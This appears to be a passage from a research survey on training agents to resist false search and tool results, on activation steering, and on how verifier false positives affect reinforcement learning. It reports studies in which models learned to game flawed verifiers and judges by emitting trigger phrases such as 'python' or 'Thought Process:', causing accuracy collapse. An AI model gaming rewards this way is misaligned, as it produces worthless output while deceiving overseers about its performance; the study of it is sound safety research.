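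This training teaches an agent how often its own final answers are right, not how often a tool's verdict is right. An agent could keep accepting every search result and only lower its reported confidence from 95% to 40%. Even so, the lower figure would help a user decide what to check.

### Training against deference

Yang and colleagues tried to stop agents from accepting false search results in the first place. They trained three models in four ways:

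- imitating 194 successful transcripts in which the search results were correct;
- imitating those plus 64 transcripts in which a model resisted a false result;
- preference optimization on 327 pairs, each favouring a response that resisted a false result over one that adopted it;
- reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, whether or not the results were correct.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage-point change in accuracy when the results were correct, and the second is the percentage-point change in how often the model adopted a false answer.

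| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results only | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| With examples of resisting | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Preference pairs | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Reward for right answers | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Only the preference pairs reduced adoption of false answers in all three models, and the reductions for GPT-OSS and Gemma were small enough that they could be due to chance. Even Qwen adopted 78% of the false answers after training.

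The training sets were small, and some of the failures have plausible explanations. A Qwen model wrote all the transcripts, so GPT-OSS and Gemma were trained to imitate another model's style, which may be why they lost more accuracy. During reinforcement learning, most of the altered searches returned only false answers, so a model could earn the reward only by recalling the right answer from memory. If all four attempts at a question failed, they earned the same score, so there was nothing to reinforce.

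A fifth method did worse. It trained Gemma 4 12B to match a teacher model's word-by-word probabilities after a mix of correct and false results. The model's accuracy with correct results fell from 93% to between 59% and 73%, and it adopted false answers slightly more often.

Even with larger training sets, developers would have to decide how many false results to include. Half of the examples in the reinforcement learning had altered results. An agent that learned to expect that error rate would be far too sceptical of a tool that is wrong 1% of the time.

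### Steering the model's internal activity

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its internal activity while it runs. Yang and colleagues first checked whether this activity marks a Python output as false even when the model accepts it. Using only the model's activity after it read the output, a simple classifier could tell accepted false outputs from accepted correct ones almost perfectly.

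They then measured the average difference in activity between false and correct outputs and added a multiple of that difference as the model continued, a method called *activation steering*. The table shows Qwen3-30B's results on 100 arithmetic problems.

| Strength | Adopts the false output | Right despite the false output | Right when the output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
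| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Weak steering helped, but strong steering made the model useless. Weak steering prevented 13 adoptions but produced only 6 more right answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, full-strength steering cut adoption from 46% to 31%, but the share of runs with no usable answer rose from 23% to 41%, which could account for the whole reduction. Steering Gemma 4 31B in the intended direction made it less accurate when the output was false, while steering it in the opposite direction at half strength raised its accuracy from 17% to 36%. So even when a model contains a signal that an output is false, there may be no simple way to make it act on that signal.

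### When the verifier rewards wrong answers

Reinforcement learning needs something to score the responses, and for mathematics and code this is usually a verifier. If the verifier has false positives, it will sometimes reward wrong answers.

A common form of reinforcement learning would still favour right answers in the earlier example of hard tasks, even though most of the rewards would go to wrong ones. The agent succeeded 2% of the time, and the verifier accepted 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so only 28% of accepted answers were right. This form of training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, which here is 0.068. A right attempt receives 0.95 on average, well above this, and a wrong one receives 0.05, slightly below it.

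The gap between the two is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, or 0.90. This difference is what matters in training, although it is a mistake to report it as a test's predictive value. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that wrong answers die out if the difference is positive and take over if it is negative. As long as it is positive, errors mainly affect how long learning takes.

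This assumes that the verifier's errors are random. If it instead always accepts wrong answers with a particular feature, and 5% of wrong answers have that feature, the false-positive rate is the same.

| Attempt | Random errors | Errors triggered by a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| Wrong, without the feature | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Wrong, with the feature | −0.02 | +0.93 |

The numbers are average rewards relative to the problem's average. Wrong answers with the feature now earn higher rewards than right ones, so training makes them more common and the false-positive rate rises.

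Experiments broadly support this distinction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), randomly corrupting up to 20% of the rewards in a coding task, whole groups of attempts at a time, changed the final results by less than a percentage point, and corrupting 30% changed them by about two points. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that corrupting 10% of individual attempts lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

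Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested triggered errors by making a verifier for arithmetic problems accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", models learned to start with it and mostly still reasoned properly. Accuracy stopped improving early, because rewarding every answer doesn't train a model to do better. When the word was "python", models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. The false-positive rate at the start of training didn't predict which outcome would occur, and training could still end in collapse when that rate was very low.

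Models can find such triggers without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept stock openings. After one model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Ordinary unit tests seem less dangerous, at least in one experiment. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a leaky set of tests with training on a stricter one. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs. On new problems, though, the difference between the two models stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. The base model already produced the same wrong outputs before training.

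A verifier's false positives can also spoil training meant to make an agent report its confidence honestly. Suppose an agent is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The verifier will then accept 42% of the agent's answers. An agent rewarded for matching its confidence to the verifier's verdicts would learn to report 42% confidence. It would appear perfectly calibrated when measured against those verdicts, even though only 20% of its answers are right.
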